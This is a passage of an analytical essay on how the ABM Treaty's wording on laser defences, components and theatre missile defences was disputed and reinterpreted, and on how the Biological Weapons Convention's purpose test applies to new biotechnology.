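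Their argument about Article II was partly grammatical. A phrase that follows a comma, such as "currently consisting of", normally adds information without narrowing the meaning. "The cabinet, currently consisting of twelve ministers" is still the cabinet when a thirteenth joins. Rhinelander also asked why the sentence included "currently" if the list was meant to be permanent. Statement D itself refers to "ABM systems based on other physical principles", which would be a contradiction if an ABM system could consist only of the components of 1972.

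The redundancy argument was harder to answer. Garthoff replied that the treaty had other redundancies, that Sofaer's version of it had some too, and that no rule forbids them. This is fair, though a little weak on its own. But Statement D had a practical use even if Article III already covered lasers. Article III describes what a permitted site may contain in terms of interceptors, launchers and radars, so it doesn't set the number of lasers a country could put there. Under Statement D, the parties had to work that out before anyone deployed one.

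The broad reading also creates a problem that its supporters did not fully solve. Statement D does not plainly ban deployment. It only makes limits on future systems subject to discussion and agreement, so if the talks failed there would be no agreed limits. This doesn't matter under the narrow reading, because Article III forbids deployment in the meantime. But if Article III does not cover lasers, as the broad reading holds, it is hard to find anything else that would stop a country from deploying one on land. The Republican staff report accepted that the Soviet Union might claim a right to deploy new fixed systems after discussion but without American consent, which would have been an odd result for an administration that regarded Soviet missile defence as a serious threat.

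The word "created" also has a meaning under the narrow reading, because the parties could create fixed land-based lasers at their test ranges, as the Joint Chiefs had wanted. The word does not show that they could also create lasers in orbit.

Harbour argues that most Soviet resistance concerned fixed systems and air defences. The two sides had dealt with mobile systems on 15 September, so a later Soviet complaint about "future systems" need not have reopened the agreement on mobile ones. In December another Soviet negotiator said that the ban on basing ABM systems in the air, in space and elsewhere was enough to deal with future systems. Rhinelander also argued from Soviet self-interest. In 1972 the Soviet Union was good at producing existing kinds of defence in large numbers, while the United States had the advantage in new technology. It would have been absurd for Soviet leaders to accept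 a permanent ban on mobile defences of the kind they could build while leaving the United States free to develop the kind it was better at. This is persuasive, but it doesn't explain why Soviet negotiators were the ones resisting limits on new technology.

Officials' descriptions of the treaty over the next thirteen years also favoured the narrow reading. During the Senate's hearings in 1972, General Bruce Palmer, the acting army chief of staff, said that the United States could look at futuristic systems "as long as they are fixed and land-based". In its arms control report for the 1984 budget year, the Reagan administration told Congress that the ban on developing and testing space-based systems applied to directed-energy weapons, the category that includes lasers. Nunn said that Sofaer had found no official American statement from before October 1985 that expressly supported the other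 view. But the State Department's lawyers argued that earlier officials had disagreed among themselves, and much of the 1972 testimony was about deployment, which nobody disputed.

On the Soviet side, General Nikolai Chervov said in April 1983 that Article V banned defences based on lasers and microwaves. By then Reagan had announced SDI, which gave the Soviet Union an obvious motive to say so. A remark by Karpov in March 1976 is better evidence because it came long before SDI. He objected to using "currently" in a new arms agreement. He explained that the word had suited the ABM Treaty because that treaty had unlimited duration and the parties had expected new kinds of system to emerge.

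### How ambiguous was it?

On 7 October 1985, the day after McFarlane's television interview, Nitze wrote to him privately that "from the legal point of view the issue is ambiguous". One group of lawyers relied on the general sense of the treaty and another on what its language and negotiating record strictly established. Nitze was later the only main American negotiator to support the broad reading in public, but in this memorandum he worried mostly about timing and consistency.

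The consistency problem concerned a large radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the United States said violated the treaty. Agreed Statement F allowed large radars for tracking objects in space, without further conditions, and the Soviet Union said that this was the radar's purpose. The American charge depended on reading Statement F in the light of the whole treaty. If the United States now insisted on reading Statement D by itself, it would be harder to object when the Soviet Union read Statement F the same way. Nitze warned that it was "not self-evident" that the United States would gain from reading the statements this way. He also noted that the traditional reading was enough for the five-year SDI programme the administration had planned.

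Irish wrote two definitions that would have avoided the dispute. Article II would clearly have left out lasers if it had covered "any current system to counter strategic ballistic missiles", and would clearly have included them if it had covered any such system, "whether based on current or new physical principles or technologies". Either definition needs only a few extra words, which the negotiators could probably have written. But the December compromise worked because each delegation could find its own draft in the result, and a clearer sentence would have forced them to discover whether they agreed.

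Irish thought that the treaty's text favoured the narrow reading on its own, but the broad one when read with Statement D. He was writing in 1986, when the negotiating record was still classified. In May 1987 the State Department released parts of it, including the account of Karpov's answer on 15 September. Irish knew from Rhinelander's testimony that the working group had apparently agreed that Article V covered new technologies, but he concluded from the Soviet objections that the Soviet delegation had rejected the group's position. The released documents weaken that conclusion. Karpov answered directly, the Americans dropped their own wording after hearing him, and the unsettled question of fixed systems can explain the later objections. On this evidence the narrow reading is better, though the case for it depends more on the negotiating record and later practice than the treaty's defenders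 liked to admit. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* also describes the treaty as banning laser-based defences, apart from research and development on land.

An outsider in 1985 could not have reached this conclusion with much confidence, because the best evidence was in secret cables. The treaty's text was unclear enough to justify consulting the negotiating record, but for nearly two years only the government that wanted to reinterpret the treaty could release the documents.

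### The Delta 181 test

Even people who accepted the broad reading had trouble applying it. Nitze gave an example in his March 1987 memorandum to Shultz. The Pentagon's SDI office was planning a space experiment for early 1988, called Delta 181, which would test only sensors in order to satisfy the narrow reading. The Defense Department wanted to add a more ambitious test, in which an orbiting interceptor would try to hit a target launched from the ground, and often cited this test as a main reason for adopting the broad reading. Government lawyers had not yet determined whether the broad reading would allow it.

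The difficulty was that the weapon was a rocket-propelled interceptor, and not a laser. It would destroy its target by collision. Nitze went through the judgments that the lawyers would need to make:

1. They had to decide whether the weapon was an "ABM interceptor missile". If it was, Article V appeared to forbid testing it from a launcher in space. If it was some other kind of missile, Article VI forbade giving it the ability to counter strategic missiles or testing it for that role.

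2. To escape Article V, the Defense Department argued that the weapon's guidance used other physical principles, because it homed in on ultraviolet and infrared radiation instead of using radar. But the United States had been working on an infrared-guided interceptor when it signed the treaty, and nobody had claimed that the treaty did not apply to it. Harold Brown, a former defence secretary, also contended that engineers had already studied much of the technology in the early 1960s, in a project called BAMBI.

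3. They then had to accept that new guidance turned the whole interceptor into a "hybrid" component based on other physical principles. American and Soviet officials had discussed hybrids in the Standing Consultative Commission in 1977 without reaching a conclusion, and the United States had chosen not to press the point.

4. If the interceptor was therefore not an ABM interceptor in the treaty's sense, Article VI seemed to apply again. The Defense Department could answer that the drafters of Article VI had been worried about upgraded anti-aircraft missiles. But they had written it in general terms that covered every component of a non-ABM system.

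5. Finally, the launcher needed an exemption of its own. The suggested reason was that it carried a sensor based on other physical principles. Nitze observed that the sensor could have gone elsewhere, and that putting it on the launcher was "merely a convenience".

Step 2 also exposed a gap in Statement D, which did not define "other physical principles". Some people took the phrase to mean principles that nobody understood in 1972. On that view even lasers might not qualify, since Smith and his colleagues had known about them. The administration took it to mean principles that the listed components did not use. Lasers qualified under that reading, but one could also argue that a new heat-seeking sensor took an ordinary rocket out of the treaty's main limits.

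Some officials wanted to go further, suggesting that if any one component of a system used other physical principles, then all of its components did. Nitze called this an interpretation broader than the broad interpretation. He applied it to the Soviet Union's Galosh system around Moscow. If Soviet engineers replaced only the interceptors' final guidance with a version based on other physical principles, this interpretation would let Moscow ignore every limit on the launchers, the radars and the rest, apart from Statement D. Nitze wrote that common sense suggested Moscow could not do so.

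His preferred solution in 1987 was to revisit an earlier proposal and work out a usable definition of components based on other physical principles, along with a rule for what counted as testing them against missiles. The negotiators had been unable to do this in 1971. Delta 181 flew in February 1988 without the interceptor test.

### Congress and the return to the narrow reading

The administration's promise to follow the narrow reading was only a policy that it could drop at any time, and Perle said openly that it was temporary. Congress responded by controlling the money. Nunn and Senator Carl Levin led the effort, and the defence authorisation act for the 1988 and 1989 budget years limited SDI to a list of tests that the Pentagon had already described and that everyone involved agreed satisfied the narrow reading. As part of a compromise with the White House, the act mentioned neither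 reading. Congress had therefore enforced the narrow reading of the treaty's general wording through a list of specific tests, which left the Pentagon's lawyers very little to interpret.

The dispute also raised the constitutional question of what the Senate had approved if a president could later adopt a new reading of a treaty. In March 1987 Sofaer testified that the Senate consents to the treaty as made, "irrespective of the explanations" it receives. He later said that he had been talking about obligations to the other country, and the administration settled on a more qualified position, that officials' statements to the Senate would bind a later president only if they had been generally understood, clearly intended and relied upon when the Senate gave its consent. Koplow argues that this "Sofaer doctrine" was unconstitutional, and that neither the president nor the Senate alone can change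 a meaning they have established together.

Nunn also warned that if the Senate could not rely on testimony, it would have to attach a formal condition to a treaty for every point it cared about, perhaps hundreds of them. It might also feel obliged to read the whole negotiating record in case the other side had agreed to something different. He said treaties burdened in this way "would sink under their own weight".

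The Senate got its opportunity with the INF Treaty. On 26 May 1988, the day before it approved the treaty, it voted 72 to 27 for a condition requiring the United States to interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate both understood it at the time of approval. That shared understanding would come from the treaty's text and officials' authoritative statements to the Senate. A president could adopt a different reading only if the Senate consented to a new treaty or protocol, or if Congress passed a law.

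Reagan exchanged the documents that brought the INF Treaty into force on 1 June, and nine days later wrote to the Senate that he did not accept any reduction in his constitutional powers. Robert Byrd, the majority leader, replied that the president had already accepted the condition by exchanging the documents. Neither side gave way, and no dispute over the INF Treaty ever required a court to decide between them. The condition applied only to that treaty and only within American law, so it did not settle what the ABM Treaty meant. But it made a similar reinterpretation politically harder, since any administration that tried one would have to justify departing from its own officials' testimony.

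The executive branch could still use the broad reading until July 1993, when the Clinton administration told the Senate that it accepted the narrow reading as correct. The change required no amendment and no negotiation with Moscow, which had rejected the broad reading from the start. No administration carried out a test that depended on the broad reading before the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

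## The ABM Treaty: the search for numbers to define a component

Early in 1987 Paul Nitze and John Rhinelander met at the State Department to compare memories of the ABM negotiations. They still disagreed about whether the treaty let the United States test lasers in space, but neither thought this was the central question any more. Rhinelander said that "the real issue is, what is a component", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

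Even on the narrow reading, the treaty's ban on testing in space covered ABM systems and components, but not every device that such a system might use. A laser weapon needs mirrors, telescopes and a power supply, and a country could put any of these in orbit if it did not count as a component. Nitze thought the two governments could test any device without limit until they agreed that it was a component. Rhinelander wanted to apply a "rule of reason", though each government would have had its own idea of what was reasonable.

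### Components, adjuncts and tests

The negotiators had supplied only the phrase "capable of substituting for" to cover anything other than the interceptor missiles, launchers and radars of 1972. They did not specify whether a device had to do a radar's whole job or just part of it, or whether "capable" meant what the device had done in a test or what an engineer could calculate that it would do. American officials called a device that helped a component without replacing it an "adjunct", and considered adjuncts exempt from the treaty's limits.

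Rhinelander's example of a hard case was the Airborne Optical Adjunct, a Boeing 767 with an infrared telescope for tracking incoming warheads. If it could replace a radar, it was an air-based component and the treaty banned testing it. The Reagan administration gave three reasons why it was not a component, and the Federation of American Scientists (1987) answered each of them in *Clarifying ABM Treaty Ambiguities*. One was that the aircraft could not stay up long enough, but it could fly for about ten hours, much like the radar aircraft the United States already used for air defence. Another was its limited signal processing, which the Soviet Union could not verify by satellite.

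The administration's last argument was that the telescope could not do a radar's job alone. The Federation, a scientists' group that lobbied on arms control, replied that an early American missile defence called Nike-Zeus had used four types of radar to find targets, pick out decoys, track the target and track the interceptor. None could have done the whole job alone, so by the administration's logic each was an adjunct to the others and Nike-Zeus had no radar component. This is a good answer to the administration's argument, but the Federation conceded that the treaty's text did not clearly favour either side.

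Tests offered another way to identify a component. The treaty forbade either country to test other missiles, launchers and radars "in an ABM mode", again without defining the phrase. In April 1972 the American delegation gave its own examples, recorded in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*. An interceptor would count as tested in an ABM mode if it flew against a target on the trajectory of a strategic missile, or to an altitude inconsistent with air defence. A radar would count if it measured such a target during re-entry. The two governments agreed on a definition in 1978 but kept its details secret.

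These criteria worked only if the other side could see what was taking part in a test. A radar can be detected by its transmissions, but an infrared telescope only receives, so an aircraft carrying one near a missile test might be guiding the interceptor or only observing the test. A country could also fly its interceptor against a satellite that moved like a missile and call it an anti-satellite test.

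### Three million watt-square-metres

The negotiators of 1972 had dealt with a similar problem for radars by setting a numerical limit. Both countries needed large radars for early warning and for tracking satellites, but a radar built for those jobs could also guide interceptors. The important type was the phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically and can follow many objects at once. The parties agreed not to deploy phased-array radars with a "potential" above three million, outside certain permitted places and purposes. They defined potential as mean emitted power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square metres.

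Take a radar with a mean power of 40,000 watts and an antenna of 60 square metres:

40,000 W × 60 m² = 2,400,000 W·m²

This is below the limit. With an antenna of 100 square metres, the same transmitter would have a potential of 4,000,000, which exceeds the limit. The builder could comply by cutting the mean power to 30,000 watts, which gives exactly 3,000,000. But a radar's ability to search the sky for distant objects depends roughly on the product of power and antenna area, so the builder would have gained little from the bigger antenna. The 10,000-ton limit on German warships did not similarly prevent builders from gaining capability while complying.

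The radar limit was also fairly easy to monitor. Satellites could photograph the antennas and pick up the transmissions, and large radars took years to build, which gave the other side warning. The parties used the figure again in 1978, when *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (Buchheim, 1978) recorded an understanding that phased-array radars used as test instruments could exceed three million only at the ABM test ranges.

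Despite the numerical limit, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar, because the limit exempted radars for tracking objects in space. The Soviet Union eventually promised to dismantle the radar.

### Numbers for lasers, mirrors and interceptors

The idea of extending this method to newer technologies came partly from scientists. The Federation proposed it to Soviet colleagues in early 1984, and technical experts from both countries endorsed it at a forum in Moscow in February 1987. By then it had also reached officials. The Reykjavik summit of October 1986 had broken down over a Soviet demand to confine tests of new defences to laboratories. Another of the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records describes a possible compromise that Yevgeny Velikhov, a leading Soviet physicist, brought to Nitze after the summit. The two countries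 would set a "quantitative boundary" for each technology, such as a level of brightness for lasers. Research below the boundary would be unrestricted. They could still test a laser above it outdoors on the ground, but not in space.

Nitze was already working on something similar. In January 1987 he sent Secretary of State Shultz a draft paper, attached to a *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*. The draft listed devices that might count as components but left most of the numbers blank. A space-based laser, for example, would count as one if its power exceeded "10n watts", with n still to be settled. The draft also brought the new technologies under Article VI, which covered testing other equipment in an ABM mode, instead of the disputed Article V. The administration could therefore have accepted limits on lasers without giving up its broad reading of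 the treaty.

Devices below Nitze's limits would have counted as "subcomponents", which either side could test freely. Nitze also wanted the Soviet Union to confirm that a test against an orbiting satellite was not a test in an ABM mode. This would have been a large exception, since satellites can simulate missiles.

The Federation's 1987 report, based on a study by its space policy specialist John Pike, supplied the numbers. By 1990 supporters of the treaty had developed a further version with two limits for each technology. A country whose device exceeded the lower limit would have to give notice, discuss the device and perhaps accept some inspection. Only devices above the much higher second limit would be illegal.

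| Technology | Nitze's draft (January 1987) | Federation of American Scientists (September 1987) | Proposals of 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasers | Power, number left blank | Brightness of 10¹⁹ watts per steradian | Brightness of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ in space, if anti-satellite lasers stayed legal |
| Particle beams | "Comparable potential effectiveness" to the lasers | The same brightness limit as lasers | Brightness of 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁷, depending on how the beam disabled a missile |
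| Mirrors | Diameter, number left blank | 5 square metres, or about 2.5 metres across | 2 to 3 metres across, in space |
| Interceptors | Space-based devices able to exceed 3 km/s | No tests above an altitude of 40 km; treaty limits below that for speeds over 4 km/s | Space-based tests only below 1 to 2 km/s, or none at all |

The laser limits in the table are further apart than they may look. Brightness measures how much power a laser concentrates into a narrow beam, and a steradian is a unit for the width of that beam in three dimensions. With perfect optics, brightness equals the laser's power times the area of its mirror, divided by the square of the wavelength. For a one-megawatt laser with a mirror of 5 square metres and a wavelength of 3 micrometres:

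(1,000,000 W × 5 m²) ÷ (0.000003 m)² ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁷ watts per steradian

The Federation's brightness limit would have allowed this laser, and the 1990 limit would have banned it from space.

The Federation accepted that a laser with a brightness of about 10¹⁶, a thousandth of its proposed limit, could have some use against missiles. It chose the high limit because it estimated that an effective defence would need lasers hundreds or thousands of times brighter than the limit. American military lasers had been getting about 100 times brighter every five years, so a country that began at the limit would still need five to ten years to reach that brightness. The 1990 limit was much closer to the brightness at which a laser could destroy even a single unprotected missile. Both choices are defensible, but the treaty's text doesn't determine either limit, so the two governments would have had to negotiate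 the numbers.

Roald Sagdeev, head of the Soviet space research programme, had a simpler suggestion that did not need numbers. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the discussions of March 1987 records that he suggested replacing the 1972 list with modern equivalents. "Radars" would become all kinds of sensor, "launchers" would include space stations, and "interceptors" would include lasers and particle beams. This would have updated the categories without settling how powerful a laser had to be to count.

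### Designing to just below the limit

One objection to any threshold is that engineers will design to just below it, and one of the officials consulted about the limits was already planning to do so. In late 1986 Nitze asked Al Mense, chief scientist of the Pentagon's SDI office, how one might limit mirrors in space. Nitze reported in an earlier *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* that Mense suggested a maximum diameter of 10 metres for seven years. But Mense did not want the limit to include the words "or equivalent capability", because his office hoped to use several small mirrors in place of a large one. Including those words would have closed this loophole, but it would also have revived the argument about capability that the number was supposed to end.

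Supporters of thresholds replied that a limit could be set so far below the capability of a useful weapon that building right up to the limit would achieve little. This argument is strong for lasers. Communications and other peaceful uses generally need only millionths or billionths of the brightness of an effective ABM laser, so there was plenty of room for a limit in between. A country could test a laser at reduced power, but it would learn little about how the full weapon would perform.

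The answer is much weaker for infrared sensors, because the mirrors planned for missile defence satellites were about the same size as those for astronomy and space tracking. The Hubble Space Telescope's 2.4-metre mirror would have fitted just inside the Federation's limit, but the 6.5-metre mirror of the James Webb Space Telescope, launched in 2021, would have exceeded it. The Federation suggested that international participation in large telescopes could reassure other countries about the telescopes' purpose, which amounts to adding a test of purpose to the numerical limit.

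A measure can also stop working as technology improves. The Federation noted that an interceptor's volume had been a fair guide to its power until small homing sensors made it possible to build capable interceptors with much smaller rockets. It wanted thresholds to follow performance as closely as possible, cover many technologies, give years of warning and cost less to monitor than they would save the parties.

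Monitoring was the other main difficulty. An outsider might misjudge a laser's power by a wide margin, and a dome usually hides the mirror of a ground-based laser when it is not in use. The Federation proposed automatic stations a few kilometres from laser sites to measure light scattered from the beam by the air. Supporters also argued that such errors would matter little because the gap between peaceful lasers and weapons was so large. The two-limit version also helped, since a doubtful reading near the lower limit would lead to a discussion instead of an accusation. But nobody had a good way to monitor the computers and software that would run a missile defence. The Federation considered these the hardest part to build, and the treaty did not limit them.

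The two countries never properly tested any of these proposals in negotiation. In January 1987 they set up a working group in Geneva on what the treaty permitted, but the American delegates had instructions only to repeat the broad reading. According to the Federation, a presidential directive barred them from detailed talks about the limits on testing and development. Nitze told Shultz that some officials in the office of the Secretary of Defense "wished to block any solution to the problem". Technical difficulties, especially with sensors, would probably have slowed agreement, but the American government did not negotiate in enough detail to find out.

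### The 1997 line between theatre and strategic defences

The question arose again in the 1990s over a much less exotic technology. After Iraq fired short-range Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia during the 1991 Gulf War, the United States became more interested in theatre missile defences, which protect troops and allies from shorter-range missiles. The ABM Treaty allowed these defences but forbade giving them the ability to counter "strategic ballistic missiles", a term it did not define. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) explains that the 1972 agreement on offensive weapons had covered a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres. If every missile with at least that range counted as "strategic", the treaty might restrict any defence against China's CSS-2, a theatre missile with a range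 of 3,500 kilometres.

The most advanced American system was THAAD, an army interceptor with a speed of about 2.8 kilometres per second. In 1993 a Pentagon review found that testing it would not comply with the treaty as officials then understood it (Podvig, *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, 2000). That November the Clinton administration proposed a dividing line to Russia in the Standing Consultative Commission, where the parties discussed such questions. An interceptor would fall under the treaty only if it had a demonstrated ability to destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres per second. The CSS-2 reached about that speed, while modern strategic missiles reached at least 7.

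Russia objected to the word "demonstrated". It feared that an American interceptor might work against Russian strategic missiles even if nobody had tested it against one. It proposed limiting the interceptor's own speed to 3 kilometres per second, which would have allowed THAAD but blocked two designs the US Navy was considering, with speeds of 4 to 4.8 kilometres per second. This was the earlier argument about "capable", now expressed in numbers. A test-based rule is easier to monitor, but it does not cover capabilities that a country has but chooses not to show.

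In January 1995, while the talks continued, the United States unilaterally declared THAAD compliant, reversing the 1993 review. It flew the first test that April. Podvig observes that Russia found it hard to complain formally about a test while still negotiating over the rule.

The two sides finally signed a pair of agreed statements in New York on 26 September 1997, together with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. They divided theatre defences by the speed of the interceptor:

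- **Up to 3 km/s:** These systems complied with the treaty automatically, provided that no test target exceeded 5 km/s or had a range over 3,500 kilometres.
- **Above 3 km/s:** The same limits applied to test targets, and the parties could not base the interceptors in space. But each country would still judge for itself whether a faster system complied with the treaty.

The 3 km/s figure therefore marked where automatic approval stopped, although some people misread it as a speed limit. The agreements settled the status of THAAD, which the United States was already testing, but left open the status of the faster systems that worried Russia most. The Clinton administration denied that Russia had a veto over these systems, while some Russian observers thought the two countries had to agree before the United States could deploy one. Russia had also wanted a ban on space-based sensors and limits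 on the number and location of each side's theatre defences, but it got neither.

Even the ban on basing interceptors in space used some of the wording from 1972. The Helsinki summit statement of March 1997, in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997), extended the ban to components based on "other physical principles" that were "capable of substituting for" interceptor missiles. These two phrases had caused the most trouble, and the negotiators reused them after four years of talks about numbers.

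The agreements never took effect. They could enter into force only with a memorandum that made Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine the Soviet Union's successors under the ABM Treaty. The US Senate had forced President Clinton to submit that memorandum for its approval, and many Republicans opposed it because they wanted the treaty to lapse. Clinton said he would wait to submit the agreements until Russia's parliament, the Duma, had approved START II, a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons. The Duma approved it in April 2000 but tied it to ratification of the New York agreements. By then the administration was seeking further changes to the ABM Treaty to allow a limited national defence, and it never sent the agreements to the Senate.

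### The American withdrawal

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice that the United States would leave the treaty. He argued that it hindered the tests needed to develop a national missile defence. Officials pointed in particular to plans to use the radar on a navy Aegis ship to track a long-range missile during an interception test, and to build five interceptor silos at Fort Greely in Alaska.

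Opponents of the decision disputed both reasons at a press conference that day, transcribed in the Arms Control Association's *ABM Treaty Withdrawal*. Lisbeth Gronlund of the Union of Concerned Scientists accepted that the ship test would violate the treaty, but argued that the test had little value because the Pentagon already knew the radar was too weak for the job. Safety rules prevented test launches from Fort Greely, an inland site, and the Pentagon hoped to have the silos there ready as an "emergency defense" by 2004. She concluded that the silos were for deployment, which the treaty prohibited in Alaska.

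Her technical argument is persuasive, and it also suggests that unclear wording did not end the treaty. Even without a brightness limit or a definition of an adjunct, the text clearly barred a ship's radar from taking part in an ABM test and a country from deploying interceptors in Alaska. The administration wanted a national missile defence, which the treaty was mainly meant to prevent.

An amendment might have allowed a small national defence while keeping other limits. Bush had promised during his campaign to offer Russia amendments, but according to Daryl Kimball, the association's director, the Bush administration refused to offer or consider any. Unclear wording may have helped the treaty last as long as it did, because in 1995 the Clinton administration could reinterpret the limits, declare THAAD compliant and begin testing it without choosing between the weapon and the treaty. Reinterpretation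 could not have permitted the Bush administration's plans, and the United States withdrew in June 2002.

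## The Biological Weapons Convention: purpose as the only test

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, about six weeks before the ABM Treaty. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction, and more than 180 countries have joined it. Under its central article, a flask of bacteria is legal or illegal depending on why its owner has it. The article contains no numbers and names no germs. The parties have never amended this wording, despite fifty years of change in biology. However, outsiders can seldom establish an owner's purpose.

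### Article I, phrase by phrase

Each party promises "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain what Article I describes. Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, a legal note for the United Nations, explains that the phrase rules out reciprocity, so a country attacked with biological weapons may not build its own in response. The list of verbs omits "use", which the Geneva Protocol already banned in war, but later conferences of the parties declared that hostile use would also violate Article I. The list also omits "research", as the ABM Treaty did. But a laboratory can hardly study a germ without acquiring or retaining it, so the laboratory still needs a peaceful reason to have it.

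The article then covers "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production". Toxins are poisons that living things make, such as ricin from castor beans, though chemists can synthesise some of them. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, his officials disagreed about whether he had given up toxins too. He renounced them separately in February 1970, however they were made, and the convention's phrase likewise includes synthesised toxins. Grammatically, "whatever their origin or method of production" seems to describe only toxins, but this matters little for a virus built in a laboratory, which is a biological agent whatever its origin.

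The ban applies to agents "of types and in quantities" that lack a peaceful justification. A strain altered to defeat a vaccine may be hard to justify in any amount, while anthrax is easy to justify in grams but very hard in tonnes. The convention sets no quantity limit for either. Reading "and" so strictly that the ban covers only agents whose type and quantity are both unjustified would defeat the treaty's purpose, because a vaccine maker could then keep tonnes of anthrax. When the United States challenged the Soviet Union over anthrax in 1980, it complained only about quantity.

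The permitted purposes are "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work includes making vaccines, and protective work includes designing masks and filters. Tuzmukhamedov notes that the convention does not define peaceful purposes further, except to mention the prevention of disease in Article X. An owner cannot satisfy Article I just by having, or claiming, good intentions, because the word "justification" means that the purpose has to account for the type and amount of material.

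A separate clause bans "weapons, equipment or means of delivery" designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". The test is what the device was designed to do, so an ordinary crop sprayer is legal even though a state could use it to spread disease. Unlike the clause on agents, this one has no exception for protective purposes.

### Where the general purpose criterion came from

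The idea of judging material by whether it exceeds peaceful needs predates the 1972 convention. In 1954 West Germany promised its western European allies not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The definitions attached to that promise exempted equipment and quantities that did not exceed peaceful civilian requirements.

Britain brought a similar test into the negotiations at Geneva. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, a British working paper proposed dealing with biological weapons first, separately from chemical ones. Hansard (1969), the record of the British Parliament, shows that the minister Fred Mulley presented a draft convention on 10 July 1969. The draft already covered agents of types and in quantities that had no peaceful justification. The Soviet Union wanted to deal with both kinds of weapon together, but in March 1971 it offered its own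 draft on biological weapons alone. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical texts that August.

A British minister told Parliament that the resulting text covered "much the same ground" as Britain's draft (Hansard, 1971). The text kept the draft's definition but dropped a provision for enforcing it, which required an automatic investigation by the UN Secretary-General whenever a state complained of a biological attack. A member of Parliament had asked the government to restore that provision.

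The drafters could have attached a list of agents, since reports by the UN and the World Health Organization had just discussed the likely ones. But a list would not have separated weapons from medicine, because vaccine makers and hospitals needed agents that would have been on it, including anthrax, plague and botulinum toxin. A closed list would also have left any new agent legal until the parties added it. Lists are mainly useful to inspectors, who need to know what to look for, as under the later Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors.

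### How the parties applied Article I to new science

Article XII provides for a review conference that must take new science into account, and the parties have held one roughly every five years since 1980. Pearson (2002), in *Relevant Scientific and Technological Developments for the First CWC Review Conference*, compared what the first four declared about Article I:

| Conference | What it declared |
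|---|---|
| 1980 | Article I had "proved sufficiently comprehensive" to cover recent developments |
| 1986 | It applied to developments in microbiology, genetic engineering and biotechnology, to "artificially created" agents and to synthetic versions of toxins |
| 1991 | It also covered agents that someone had "altered" |
| 1996 | It also covered the components of agents, and developments in molecular biology and genome studies |

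These declarations had some of the weaknesses of a list. The 1991 version left out the words "or other biological" before "agents", apparently by accident, and the 1996 conference put them back. At a workshop in Prague in 2001, specialists tried adding neuroscience, bioinformatics and several other fields to the 1996 version. They concluded that an ever longer list was unworkable and that "life sciences" would work better. In 2011, the Seventh Review Conference declared that Article I applies to all developments in the life sciences and other relevant fields.

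The review conferences adopt their declarations by consensus. That makes the declarations much better evidence of the treaty's agreed meaning than the UN General Assembly's divided vote on tear gas was of the Geneva Protocol's. A declaration is also far quicker to adopt than an amendment, which each country must ratify. But one government can block a declaration, and the Fifth Review Conference, which began in 2001, ended without one.

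### Synthetic DNA, gene drives, mirror organisms and AI

Companies can now make DNA to order from a digital sequence, and a skilled customer could assemble some viruses from the pieces. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, a 2026 book chapter by Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, argues that the convention covers this. It relies on Article I's wording, the convention's purpose and the review conferences' declarations, which are surely enough for a finished virus. The case for covering a DNA fragment is less obvious because a fragment isn't an organism, but the 1996 declaration on components helps. The chapter's appeal to a general principle that international law is technology-neutral is weaker. The International Court of Justice did apply the general law of war to nuclear weapons, but a treaty's wording can still be specific to one technology, as the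 INF Treaty's was to ground-launched missiles.

A gene drive is a genetic change that an organism passes to nearly all its offspring, so it can spread through a wild population. Scientists hope to use one against malaria mosquitoes, and a hostile state might use one to damage a neighbour's farming. *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025) concludes that Article I covers gene drives and other emerging technologies because it depends on purpose. But the paper also reports a dispute over whether the convention covers insects. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop pest, the insect *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft. In the meetings that followed, Denmark and the Netherlands said that the convention did not cover insects. If they were right, a gene drive carried by an insect might fall outside the ban even if its purpose was hostile. The 1954 definitions had avoided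 this problem by naming harmful insects.

Mirror organisms, which were still speculative in 2025, would consist of mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. A mirror bacterium built as a weapon would be illegal, since the convention covers artificially created microbes. But much of the concern about mirror bacteria is that people and animals might have little immunity to them, so even an accidental release could be disastrous. Article I does not forbid a laboratory to make one for peaceful research, because it restricts microbes according to their purpose rather than how dangerous they are.

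AI-designed agents are a similar case to synthetic DNA. Bijl and colleagues point out that a pathogen designed by AI is still a pathogen. When the parties met in August 2026, the chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, mentioned recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not seen in nature. The convention clearly applies once someone makes such a virus for hostile purposes, but it is harder to say when it begins to apply to the software, the sequence file or the automated laboratory that would make the virus.

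*Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (Giordano, 2025) focuses mainly on this earlier stage. Giordano argues that definitions that worked in 1972 are now strained, because governments can dispute when gene editing or automated fermentation stops being peaceful research and becomes preparation for a weapon. He proposes an annex, updated on a regular schedule, listing categories of concern and agreed signs of suspicious activity. The word "develop" in Article I probably covers some work done before an agent exists, but the convention does not specify how much.

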